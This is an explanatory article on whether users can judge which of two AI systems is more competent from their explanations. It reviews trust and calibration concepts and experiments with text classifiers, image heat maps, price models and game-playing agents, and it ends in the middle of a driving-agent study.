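# Measuring whether users can tell which of two AI systems is more competent from their explanations

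## Trust, reliance and competence

Explainable AI is a field of computer science that studies how to make the workings of AI systems understandable to the people who use them. In this field, an explanation is anything a system shows beyond its answer to account for that answer. Papers often justify the work on the grounds that users who can see how a system reached its answer should be better able to judge how much to trust it. One way to test this is to show people the answers and explanations of two systems, one of which the researchers know to be more accurate, and ask which system is better.

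Some purchasing decisions take the same form. Suppose an insurance company wants software that sorts incoming claims into those it can pay at once and those an investigator should see. Two vendors offer systems. The company has no labelled test data (past claims for which the right decision is known), so the claims manager cannot count each system's errors. Each vendor has given her a demonstration of a few dozen decisions, with an explanation for each.

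She wants to know which system is more competent. Competence is how often a system is right on a stated kind of task, measured independently of what users think of it. The kind of task has to be stated because a score on one collection of cases may not carry over to another. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier (a program that assigns each item to one of a fixed set of classes) to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of the posts kept out of training. Their explanation method, LIME, showed that the words behind a decision included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier's 94% accuracy on that collection was therefore a poor guide to how it would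 do on other writing about religion.

### Kinds of explanation

Given a text, a system can highlight the words that most influenced its answer, often with colours or weights that show whether each word counted for or against that answer. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a program predicts flu, and the display marks "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the diagnosis and "no fatigue" as evidence against it.

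A heat map, or saliency map, does the same for an image by colouring the regions that most influenced the answer. On a photograph of a damaged car, it might highlight the dent in the door or an irrelevant detail, such as the date stamp in the corner.

Some systems are agents that act over many steps, as a game-playing program does, so no single answer represents their overall behaviour. A behaviour summary shows a short selection of situations and what the agent did in each. The viewer has to infer the agent's general strategy from the selection.

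A language model can also write an argument for its answer in ordinary prose. Readers can check the facts and logic, at least on subjects they know, but a model can write a fluent argument even for a wrong answer.

A reasoning trace is the text of intermediate steps that a language model produces before it gives its answer. It tends to be longer and less tidy than a written argument, with false starts and corrections left in. Neither kind of text is guaranteed to match the computation behind the answer. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that correct answers can come with incorrect explanations, and vice versa.

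### Trust and reliance

Explainable AI researchers took much of their vocabulary for trust and reliance from earlier research on autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers. The standard reference is Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which defines trust as an attitude, namely a person's expectation that an agent will help achieve her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the user follows, changes or ignores the system's answer.

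Trust and reliance do not always go together. Lee and See, following an older psychological model, place trust in the middle of a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to actions, and other factors affect the later steps. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because he has no time to engage it, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. His workload and his confidence in his own skill also affect whether he uses it. Conversely, a claims handler who thinks little of the company's software may have to use it anyway. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what people will do. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, cites experiments in which people's trust ratings did not correspond with their actions.

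People can rely on automation too much or too little, and Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. With AI advice, over-reliance means accepting wrong answers, under-reliance means rejecting right ones, and appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors.

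It also matters whether the user is making a system-level or a case-level judgement. The claims manager judges once which product is better overall. A handler who later works with the product judges every few minutes whether a particular decision is right. Ribeiro and colleagues make the same distinction between trusting a model and trusting a prediction.

Someone can be good at judging a system's overall competence without being good at deciding when to rely on its answers, and vice versa. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical model that performs no better than chance on a two-way decision but whose errors follow a pattern, which an explanation reveals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a model is right on 90% of windscreen claims and 10% of all others, and that the two groups are equally large. Its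 overall accuracy is 50%, so a manager who rates it no better than chance is correct. Yet a claims handler who understands the pattern can follow the model on windscreen claims, reverse its decision on all others, and be right 90% of the time. Conversely, someone can correctly pick the better of two systems and then accept every one of its mistakes.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust fits a system. Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Resolution is how finely trust varies with capability. It is poor when large differences in capability correspond to only small differences in trust. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to particular parts of the system or particular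 moments, rather than to the system as a whole.

Calibration and resolution are easy to confuse. In an invented example, system A is right 90% of the time and system B 60%, and three buyers estimate how often each is right.

| Buyer | Expects of A (true value 90%) | Expects of B (true value 60%) | Calibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 60% | good | good |
| Ben | 70% | 40% | 20 points too low on both | good |
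| Carla | 76% | 74% | too low on A, too high on B | poor |

All three choose A when asked which system is better. This pairwise comparison measures only which system a person ranks higher. It would not show that Ben might refuse to buy either product, or that Carla would take B for a small discount. Averaging Carla's answers would not reveal her error either, because her mean expectation of 75% equals the true mean.

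Specificity has two forms. If the claims software handles typed forms well and handwritten ones badly, a user whose trust has high functional specificity trusts it only on the typed ones. If her trust has high temporal specificity, it drops in the week after a faulty update and recovers when the vendor fixes the fault. Case-level judgement requires very high specificity, because trust has to vary from one answer to the next.

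Lee and See name three things a person can base such trust on: performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). Performance is close to competence. A buyer without labelled data has little direct evidence of performance, and the explanations mostly give her information about process. According to Lee and See, people do infer one from the other. Every study that asks people to judge competence from explanations depends on that inference being sound.

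Even a careful buyer can fail to tell from explanations which system is more competent. Jacovi and colleagues hold that seeing a system's reasoning produces well-founded trust only if the user understands the true reasoning process and it matches her prior idea of good reasoning on the task. A claims manager knows that a date stamp should not decide a claim. A layperson looking at the heat map of a tissue scan may have no such prior idea, so even a faithful and simple explanation gives her no basis for judging the system. Jacovi and colleagues say trust can also come from outward behaviour, such as a record of correct answers on representative cases, but the claims manager has no such record.

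### Warranted trust, and why it leads to comparing two systems

Jacovi and colleagues ask where trust comes from, a question that calibration leaves open. They require trust to have a stated object, which they call a contract, meaning the behaviour the user expects from the system. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can uphold the contract. When the contract is to decide claims correctly, trustworthiness is the same as competence. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise.

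Their example is a polished interface. Well-funded developers tend to produce both polished interfaces and accurate models, so a user who trusts polished interfaces will often be trusting an accurate model. This trust is still unwarranted, because it would not change if someone made the model worse without telling the user. They cite a study of a clinical tool in which the interface could raise doctors' confidence without significantly raising their accuracy. Likewise, distrust is warranted when the system's incapacity causes it.

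The definition yields a test in three steps:

1. Measure the user's trust.
2. Change the system's real trustworthiness, for instance by handicapping it, improving it, or replacing it with an oracle that is always right.
3. Measure the trust again.

The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

Step two in effect creates a second system, and the experimenter controls how much its competence differs from the first's. Instead of measuring trust before and after, the experimenter can show people both versions with their explanations and ask which is better. If people cannot tell, their trust does not reflect competence. Miller, who had also worked on the formalization, made this idea a requirement for studies of explanations and called it manipulated trustworthiness. He argues that a finding such as "explanation method X raised trust more than the baseline" means nothing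 unless the researcher knows how trustworthy the system was. If the system is worse than users believed, a good explanation should lower their trust. In one design he describes, participants gain experience with two agents of different quality, but only the researchers know how good each one is. The participants then choose which agent should carry out the next task.

The side-by-side comparison loses some of the control that the three-part test provides. When researchers handicap a model, they can keep the interface, explanation style and speed the same, so a shift in trust has only one likely cause. Two vendors' products differ in all of these at once. A buyer who picks the more competent product may have been responding to its better prose, and researchers can't tell from the choice alone. Even with a handicapped copy, participants may identify the weaker model from answers they can see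 are wrong rather than from its explanations. Researchers can check for this by showing another group only the answers.

Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust exists only where the user faces a risk, and that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. The claims manager will be held responsible for a bad purchase, but a participant paid a flat fee has nothing to lose, so experimenters attach points or bonuses to good decisions. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) found an element of risk in 78.3% of the user studies they examined, mostly in the form of points or bonuses.

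### Rival definitions of appropriate trust

The 65 papers in the same review, published between 2012 and mid-2022, do not give "appropriate trust" a single meaning. Mehrotra and colleagues found the related terms "calibrated trust" in 16 papers, "appropriate reliance" in eight and "warranted trust" in six, and authors often used such terms interchangeably. About 40% of the papers measured trust by what people reported, about 26% by what they did, and about 20% by both. The rest were theoretical.

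Suppose the claims software is right 80% of the time. A handler believes this because he read the figure in a brochure, and he accepts every decision the software makes. Mehrotra and colleagues would call his trust appropriate, because they define appropriate trust as a match between a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness and its actual trustworthiness. Another definition in their table is the fraction of tasks on which a person used the model's correct predictions and did not use its wrong ones. He scores 80% on that measure, and all his errors are over-reliance. His trust is unwarranted under the causal definition of Jacovi and colleagues, because he would have believed the brochure whatever the software was like. Mehrotra and colleagues accept this and say that appropriate trust need not be warranted. They also reserve "calibrated trust" for trust that has been corrected over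 repeated use, a distinction many other authors do not make.

From here on, "calibrated trust" and "appropriate trust" both mean trust that matches the system's actual competence, except where a source defines them otherwise. The behavioural definition belongs under appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis distinguish three competing views of appropriate reliance, each with its own formulas.

Satisfaction, unlike trust, concerns how clear, complete, useful or pleasing a user finds an explanation. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define it as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. They distinguish it from the goodness of an explanation, which independent judges assess with a checklist. In the questionnaires printed in *Features of Explainability* (2022), a study of explanations for an app, a typical satisfaction item reads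 "This explanation of how the app works has sufficient detail", while a typical trust item reads "The app is very reliable." A user can agree with the first and reject the second, for instance when a detailed explanation reveals that the app follows a bad rule. Hoffman and colleagues hypothesized that satisfying explanations lead to a better understanding of the system, which in turn leads to appropriate trust. Their satisfaction scale also asks whether the explanation shows how accurate the system is and when to trust it. A user who rates those items highly thinks she can judge the system's competence, but she may think so simply because she likes the explanation.

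## Asking users to pick the better of two classifiers

The side-by-side comparison of AI systems goes back to an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, who used it to test LIME on text classifiers. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) adapted it to heat maps in *Grad-CAM*. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) compared nine ways of highlighting text, two of them random. The classifiers in all three experiments were small and weak by current standards, so the success rates are a poor guide to how people would judge a current system. But anyone running such a study today faces the same design choices.

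### The design step by step

In its full form, the experiment has four steps:

1. Choose two models and measure how often each is right on labelled data. One should be clearly more accurate.
2. Select inputs on which both models give the same answer.
3. Show participants each input, the shared answer and the two models' explanations side by side.
4. Ask which model is better.

Because the researchers have measured both models' performance, they can mark each choice as right or wrong. Using two models also protects the result from a general rise or fall in trust, since a participant who becomes equally more suspicious of both will still choose the same one. Ribeiro and colleagues ran another experiment with only one model, a deliberately bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 participants trusted it, and afterwards only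 3 did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, so most participants did notice the flaw. But because the experiment had no good classifier, we can't tell from the trust figures whether explanations would have lowered trust in a good one too.

The same-answer rule stops participants from picking the better model by its answers. Suppose claims model A is right on 90% of claims and model B on 80% (invented numbers), each claim has two possible decisions, and the models' errors are independent. The models will disagree on 26% of claims, and A will be right on 69% of those. Without the rule, a participant who can work out the correct decision by reading the claim would favour A on most of these claims without looking at any explanation.

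This rule makes the task harder because it ensures that the two models are equally accurate on the inputs participants see. Participants have to infer from the explanations how each model will do on other inputs. The rule also leaves few errors to look at. In the invented example, both models are right on 97% of the claims they agree on. Researchers who want to know whether explanations of wrong answers help participants identify the weaker model have to select shared errors on purpose.

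Studies word the question differently. Ribeiro and colleagues asked which algorithm would perform best in the real world, Selvaraju and colleagues asked which model was more reliable, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni asked which was more reasonable. A participant can find one model's highlighted words more reasonable without expecting that model to make fewer mistakes. Asking which model will be more accurate on a stated kind of task is a safer way to get a judgement of competence.

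Researchers control for position by varying which model appears on the left, so that a participant who always picks the left one will be right about half the time. They also need a control condition with placebo explanations, which carry no information about the system's reasoning or accuracy, such as highlights on randomly chosen words instead of the words that influenced the model. If participants choose just as well with random highlights, the content of the real explanations did not help them.

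### Choosing between text classifiers when the test score misleads

Ribeiro and colleagues started with the newsgroup classifier that had learned to recognise atheist posts by words such as "Posting" and "Host". To test it on other writing about religion, they collected 819 web pages about Christianity and 819 about atheism. The classifier was right on only 57.3% of them. They then removed many of the words that would not help classify other writing from the newsgroup posts, and trained a second classifier of the same type on the result. The second classifier was right on 69.0% of the web pages.

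The order was reversed on the newsgroup test set, where the original classifier scored 94.0% and the cleaned one scored 88.6%. Someone who relied on the test score would have picked the wrong classifier, so in this case explanations could add to the usual evidence.

To explain one prediction, LIME makes many copies of the text with random words deleted and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum of the words to those outputs, giving more influence to copies closer to the original. The words with the largest weights become the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with a greedy method. This method removes the most influential words one by one until the classifier changes its answer, then presents the removed words as the explanation.

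Users can't read explanations for thousands of documents, so the experimenters also compared two ways of choosing a few: picking at random and a method they call submodular pick. Submodular pick gives a word a high importance score if it has large weights in the explanations of many documents. It then selects documents one at a time, each time choosing the one whose explanation adds new words with the highest total importance. This avoids showing users the same few words repeatedly.

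Combining the two explanation methods with two ways of choosing documents gave four conditions, with 100 participants in each. Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They had basic knowledge of religion but were not machine learning experts. Each participant looked at six documents, with at most six words in each explanation, then chose the algorithm they thought would perform better in the real world and explained why.

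Participants in the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues chose the better classifier 89% of the time when they saw LIME explanations for documents selected by submodular pick. They did worse in the other three conditions, though Ribeiro and colleagues describe the results in all four as good. Submodular pick gave better results than selecting documents at random, and LIME gave better results than the greedy method with either way of selecting them. Most participants said they chose the classifier that used more meaningful words.

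The 89% comes from a single pair of classifiers, and the difference between them was easy to see. The experimenters had made the better classifier by removing words with no connection to religion, so participants could recognize the worse one by the presence of such words. In a follow-up, other workers marked words that the worse classifier should stop using. When submodular pick chose the documents, the workers removed about 200 words on average. At least half of the workers marked 174 of these, and all of them marked 68. Laypeople evidently agreed on which words were irrelevant, but they might not agree on what was wrong with a model whose failures were harder to see.

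Ribeiro and colleagues do not mention limiting the documents to those on which both classifiers agreed, and no group of participants saw random words. They also ran the comparison with simulated users, who never miss a suspicious word. They added ten artificial features to collections of product reviews. Each feature was twice as common in one class as in the other during training and validation, but equally common in both on the final test. They trained pairs of classifiers whose validation scores were within 0.1 percentage points of each other but whose test scores differed by at least 5 points. The simulated users distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in an explanation, and picked the classifier with fewer predictions that depended on those features.

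Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick did best here too. A simulation like this shows whether the explanations contain enough information to identify the better model, but not whether a person would recognise that information. It therefore works best as a check before recruiting participants. If a perfectly attentive simulated user cannot pick the better model, real participants are unlikely to do so.

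### Rating image classifiers by their heat maps

Selvaraju and colleagues say their evaluation of heat maps was similar to LIME's human studies, and they applied the same-answer rule strictly. They compared AlexNet and VGG-16, two neural networks that recognise objects in photographs. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of labelled photographs, VGG-16 had a mean average precision of 79.09 and AlexNet had 69.20. This measure has a maximum of 100 and is high when a classifier ranks photographs that contain an object above those that do not.

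The participants saw pictures made with either Guided Backpropagation or Guided Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation traces the network's output back to individual pixels. Its pictures are finely detailed but tend to highlight everything in the photograph, so the pictures for "dog" and "cat" can look almost identical. Grad-CAM is coarser but more selective. It measures how strongly each pattern detector in a late layer of the network affects the score for one class, adds up the detectors' maps, weighted by those strengths, and keeps only the regions that count in favour of the class. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two pictures together, which leaves fine detail only in the region relevant to that class.

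The experimenters used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly. They showed 54 Mechanical Turk workers the name of the object with one picture from each network, swapping which network came first. The workers rated the networks' relative reliability on a five-point scale, scored from +2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable) to −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable), with 0 for no difference. The mean score was +1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

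Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that people can identify the more accurate classifier from the explanations alone. In a shorter account of the study, Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, write that workers with Guided Grad-CAM scored VGG-16 as "clearly more reliable". But their mean score of 1.27 is closer to "slightly", which counts as 1, than to "clearly". The mean also doesn't show how many choices were correct. A score of +1.00 could come from every worker answering "slightly" for VGG-16, or from three quarters answering "clearly" for VGG-16 and one quarter "clearly" for AlexNet. The researchers published no measure of spread or significance test for these ratings, so it is also uncertain whether Guided Grad-CAM was really better than Guided Backpropagation.

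### Comparing real explanations with random highlighting

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni set up a more demanding test using two collections of text. The models sorted Amazon product reviews into positive and negative, and abstracts of scientific papers from the arXiv preprint server into computer science, mathematics and physics.

For each collection, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni trained a good model and a worse one with the same architecture. They trained the worse Amazon model for one pass over its data and the good one for eight. The worse arXiv model had as many training examples as the good one, but from only one narrow topic in each subject (computation and language, dynamical systems, and quantum physics). They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On the Amazon reviews, the good model scored 0.90 and the worse one 0.81.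 On the arXiv abstracts, the good model scored 0.94 and the worse one 0.85.

Participants saw a text, the class that both models had assigned to it, and up to three highlighted fragments for each model. They chose the model that seemed more reasonable and said whether they were confident. A correct choice scored 1 if confident and 0.5 if not, a wrong choice scored −1 or −0.5 on the same basis, and "no preference" scored 0. Each collection supplied 50 texts that both models had classified correctly and 50 that both had misclassified.

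Two of the nine highlighting methods were random baselines, one picking single words and the other phrases of two to four words. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also tested word and phrase versions of LRP and DeepLIFT, which both pass the network's output back through its layers to calculate how much each word contributed to it. The other three methods were LIME, a version of Grad-CAM that they adapted to text, and decision trees (sequences of yes-or-no tests) that imitate the network and yield the phrases that passed those tests.

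Three Mechanical Turk workers answered each Amazon question. The arXiv questions required some scientific knowledge, so a graduate or postgraduate student in a relevant subject answered each one. The mean scores were as follows.

| Highlighting method | Amazon, all texts | arXiv, both models right | arXiv, both models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 | −0.16 | −0.07 |
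| LIME | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| LRP, phrases | −0.07 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.06 | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Grad-CAM for text | 0.07 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 | −0.22 | −0.03 |

On the Amazon reviews, the best method scored 0.07, which was not significantly better than random highlighting. The workers also hardly agreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, was about 0.05.

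On the arXiv abstracts, the phrase versions of LRP and DeepLIFT helped somewhat when both models were right. A score of 0.24 would mean 62% correct choices if every participant had been confident. The random baselines fell below zero on these texts, although random highlights cannot steer participants toward the worse model. Each figure in the last two columns averages only 50 answers, so a deviation of 0.1 or more could easily be chance. When both models were wrong, no method stood out. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that even a good model's evidence for a wrong answer is usually unconvincing.

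Some participants judged the models partly by features of the display that had little to do with the models' quality. When two explanations were about equally sensible, people tended to prefer the one with more highlighted text. This may have hurt the decision trees, because the tree for the better model often highlighted only a few relevant phrases. Participants also said they marked a model down for oddly cut fragments, such as one that began with the last word of a sentence and ran into the next. Researchers can remove both cues by showing the same number of fragments for each model and cutting them at natural boundaries.

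LIME's results show that a method can be good for one purpose of explanation and useless for another. In a separate task, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni showed people only the fragments that a good model had relied on and asked them to guess which class it had chosen. LIME did best, whether the model's answer was right or wrong. It scored 0.69 on Amazon and 0.70 on arXiv, against 0.06 and 0.07 for random words. But it scored about zero when people compared two models. A method that finds convincing words for whatever answer a model gives may make a weak model look as sensible as a strong one.

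### Why the image and text results disagree

Selvaraju and colleagues' scale has the same five steps as Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's, but runs to 2 instead of 1. Halving Selvaraju and colleagues' means gives 0.50 and 0.64, while Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's best scores were 0.07 for the Amazon reviews and 0.24 for the easier half of the arXiv abstracts. The results are far apart, although the comparison is rough because the first scale measures how large a difference people saw and the second measures how sure they were.

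The size of the accuracy gap is unlikely to be the main reason the results differed. It was about 10 points between VGG-16 and AlexNet and 9 points in both text experiments, although the measures are not the same. The kind of gap probably matters more. The worse arXiv model was trained on narrow topics, so it may have relied on words that a scientist would not expect to identify a whole discipline. The worse Amazon model's training had stopped early, and it may have used much the same words as the better model, but less effectively. However, students judged the arXiv models and crowd workers judged the Amazon models, so the participants' knowledge could also explain why the arXiv results were better.

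Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 result fits the same explanation. Their participants used LIME to choose the better classifier 89% of the time, while LIME didn't help Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's participants. One of the classifiers in the 2016 study relied on words from the headers of newsgroup posts, which any reader could see were irrelevant. Participants in that study also saw six documents, with up to six words per explanation, before making a single choice, while Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's participants judged from one text and three fragments at a time.

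Workers in the image study may also have preferred VGG-16 because its pictures looked sharper. AlexNet's first layer moves across the image in steps of four pixels and VGG-16's in steps of one, so pictures traced back to the pixels can look finer for VGG-16 regardless of which network is more often right. In an earlier experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues, 43 workers had to say which object was depicted in pictures made from photographs containing two kinds of object. They were right 44.44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation, below the 50% expected from guessing, and 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM.

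Workers who could not tell from a Guided Backpropagation picture which object the network had responded to presumably learned little about its reasoning. Other workers who saw the same kind of picture still rated VGG-16 as more reliable by a full point. The pictures' appearance may have decided these ratings. The results don't prove this, because the two experiments used different selections of photographs, but nothing in the design rules it out.

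A random baseline would have helped settle the matter. The researchers could have shuffled each network's real pictures among photographs of the same kind of object, so that the pictures kept their usual sharpness but no longer matched the photographs. If workers still preferred VGG-16 by a point, the preference would come from the look of the pictures. Random dots would be a poorer baseline, because workers would see at once that something was wrong.

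Using a single pair of networks causes a similar problem. VGG-16 was the more accurate network, but its pictures also had their own style, so a preference for it could reflect either difference. Recruiting more workers would not separate the two. Researchers would need several pairs, including some in which the less accurate network produces the sharper pictures. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used only two pairs, but the models in each pair had the same architecture, which removes one source of visible difference.

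### When participants can see the models' errors

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, ran a larger experiment modelled on LIME's. They asked 796 Mechanical Turk workers which of two models would more accurately predict the nightly price of Airbnb listings. The researchers trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, then tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the correct choice. As in the newsgroup experiment, the validation scores were misleading, because the Los Angeles model had the higher one, measured on its own city's listings.

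Each worker made ten choices. The explanations were bar charts of the features that mattered most to each model, such as the number of bedrooms. Some workers saw bars from ridge or lasso regression, two simple kinds of model that give each feature a weight, which can serve directly as the explanation. Others saw bars from SHAP, a method that divides a more complex model's prediction among its features. A control group saw random numbers. Half of the conditions used 19 features and half used 27. The percentages of correct choices were:

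| Source of the bars | 19 features | 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge regression | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso regression | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

Workers who saw random bars and 27 features were right 60.2% of the time, although the bars contained no useful information. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these workers were looking at the errors. The two models could predict different prices for the same listing, and the display showed each model's prediction and error. A worker who always picked the model with the smaller error would have been right on five of the ten listings in the 19-feature version and six of the ten in the 27-feature version. Workers' actual accuracy was very close to this, even though the instructions warned that a smaller error on one listing did not make a model better overall. Dinu and colleagues say that confirming this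 explanation would take another experiment, but it still illustrates well why Selvaraju and colleagues hid such differences by using only cases where both models gave the same answer.

The SHAP success rate of 69.5% is almost 20 points above an even split but only 9 points above the rate for the control group, which saw random bars. Without that control, readers would probably have credited SHAP with the whole difference from an even split.

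Some of the four explanation methods were also tested on easier pairs of models than others. With SHAP and 27 features, the New York model's accuracy score on the test listings was 0.65 and the Los Angeles model's was 0.29. With ridge regression and 19 features, the scores were 0.448 and 0.440, a difference too small to expect any explanation to reveal. Part of SHAP's advantage may therefore come from an easier choice. The difference in scores doesn't fully account for the results, since workers with ridge regression and 27 features were right less than half the time despite scores of 0.61 and 0.46. To compare explanation methods fairly, researchers should apply all of them to the same pair of models, as Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni did.

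Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number of bars shown, from 1 to 19, affected success. The particular listing had a larger effect than almost every other factor in their statistical model, including most of the differences between explanation methods. The result of a study with only a handful of inputs may therefore depend largely on which ones the researchers chose.

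## Asking users to pick the better of two agents or language models

In the classifier experiments, researchers could select inputs on which both models gave the same answer, so participants could tell the models apart only by their explanations. Matching outputs this way is rarely possible for agents that act over many steps. Two Pacman programs that turn different ways at the first junction will soon be in different parts of the maze, facing different decisions. Free text is also hard to match, because two language models hardly ever write the same paragraph. People comparing such systems therefore see how well each one performed as well as the explanation for it, and they could use either to choose correctly.

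Researchers also have to decide which behaviour to show people, because a game-playing agent makes thousands of moves and most are uninteresting. They therefore show a behaviour summary made of short video clips, and they mainly vary how they choose the clips. The clips serve as the explanation, but they can also contain direct evidence of how competent the agent is, such as the agent losing a life.

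### How a program chooses the clips

The agents in these studies learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, collects rewards such as game points, and gradually favours the actions that lead to more reward. Many such agents store Q-values, which are estimates of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given situation, or state, and then carrying on as usual.

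Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used these estimates to pick the clips. They defined the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a available in state s.

In an invented example, Pacman is at a junction and the agent expects 900 points from going left, 880 from going up and 300 from going right, where there is a ghost. The importance of this state is 600. In an empty corridor, where the two directions are worth 900 and 890, the importance is 10.

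The HIGHLIGHTS program runs 50 simulated games and keeps a list of the five most important states so far. A new state replaces the least important one on the list if it is more important. Each listed state is shown in a 40-step clip that includes how the agent got there and what it did next.

The five most important states may be near copies of one another, such as five narrow escapes from a ghost. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already on the list and replaces that one if the new state is more important. A less important state can stay on the list if it differs from the others.

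Both versions depend on the agent's own estimates, and Amir and Amir warn that a poor agent may not recognise the states that people would consider important. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that these importance measures also tend to select extreme behaviour, because they favour states where the agent risks doing very badly. Viewers can't work out an agent's average score from such clips, and can at best tell which of two agents handles dangerous moments better.

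### Choosing a Pacman agent

Amir and Amir trained three Pacman agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents then averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. In the first experiment, 40 Mechanical Turk workers learned the rules, passed a quiz and watched clips of two agents at a time, with the score hidden. They chose which agent should play for them and earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct choice.

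Every participant compared all three pairs of agents with three kinds of summary: one from HIGHLIGHTS, one of randomly chosen clips, and one of the first clips of the agent's play, as if the viewer had watched from the start until time ran out. In a second experiment, 48 workers compared HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips.

Amir and Amir express the differences as odds ratios. The odds are the number of correct choices divided by the number of wrong ones, and the odds ratio is the odds with one method divided by the odds with another. The last column below converts each ratio into a success rate for the first method, assuming that users chose correctly 50% of the time with the second.

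| Methods compared | Odds ratio | Success rate if the second method gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS and first clips | 12.09 | 92% |
| HIGHLIGHTS and random clips, experiment 1 | 2.38 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS and random clips, experiment 2 | 3.06 | 75% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips | 5.15 | 84% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and HIGHLIGHTS, two weakest agents only | 4.2 | 81% |

The first clips were especially misleading when participants compared the weakest agent with the strongest, which should have been the easiest choice. The strongest agent seems to have taken more risks early in the game, and participants often wrote that it was playing dangerously. Random clips did better than the first clips. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS was significantly better than random clips only for the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, but it was better for all three pairs when Amir and Amir combined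 both experiments.

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on HIGHLIGHTS only when participants compared the two weakest agents, which were also the closest in skill. Its summary of the weaker agent included a clip in which a ghost caught Pacman, and participants often gave this as the reason for their choice. Anyone who sees one agent die and the other survive can choose correctly without understanding either agent's strategy. Other participants looked at how much of the board an agent had cleared, or approved of an agent because "He went the way I would have."

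Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had chosen the better agent. In the first experiment, participants comparing the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games chose the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see only a short summary don't know what it leaves out.

### Deciding when to take the wheel

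A buyer may want to know when to step in as well as which agent is better. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) proposed showing people an agent's critical states, where the choice of action matters a great deal. They compared the Q-value of the best action with the average over all actions, so a single terrible option counts for less than it does in HIGHLIGHTS. If a self-driving car's critical states include encounters with pedestrians on a crosswalk but not with pedestrians elsewhere, a passenger knows to be ready to brake for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

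Huang and colleagues' first study used the video game Pong and 72 Mechanical Turk workers. To find out which errors people notice, they made up sets of critical states with at most one error in each. Participants who saw the agent make a wrong move in a critical state trusted it significantly less than those who saw only correct moves. Trust did not fall significantly when the set left out a critical state or included a harmless state as critical. People seem to notice a bad move much more readily than a gap in what the agent has learned.

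The second study used two real driving agents, one trained for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. Their overall performance was close, as the better agent crashed once every 700 time steps and the worse once every 640, but the worse agent failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Sixty workers in three groups saw either ten critical states for each agent, a one-minute drive by each agent, or randomly chosen states. They rated their trust and then said how likely they would be to take control in nine traffic situations.

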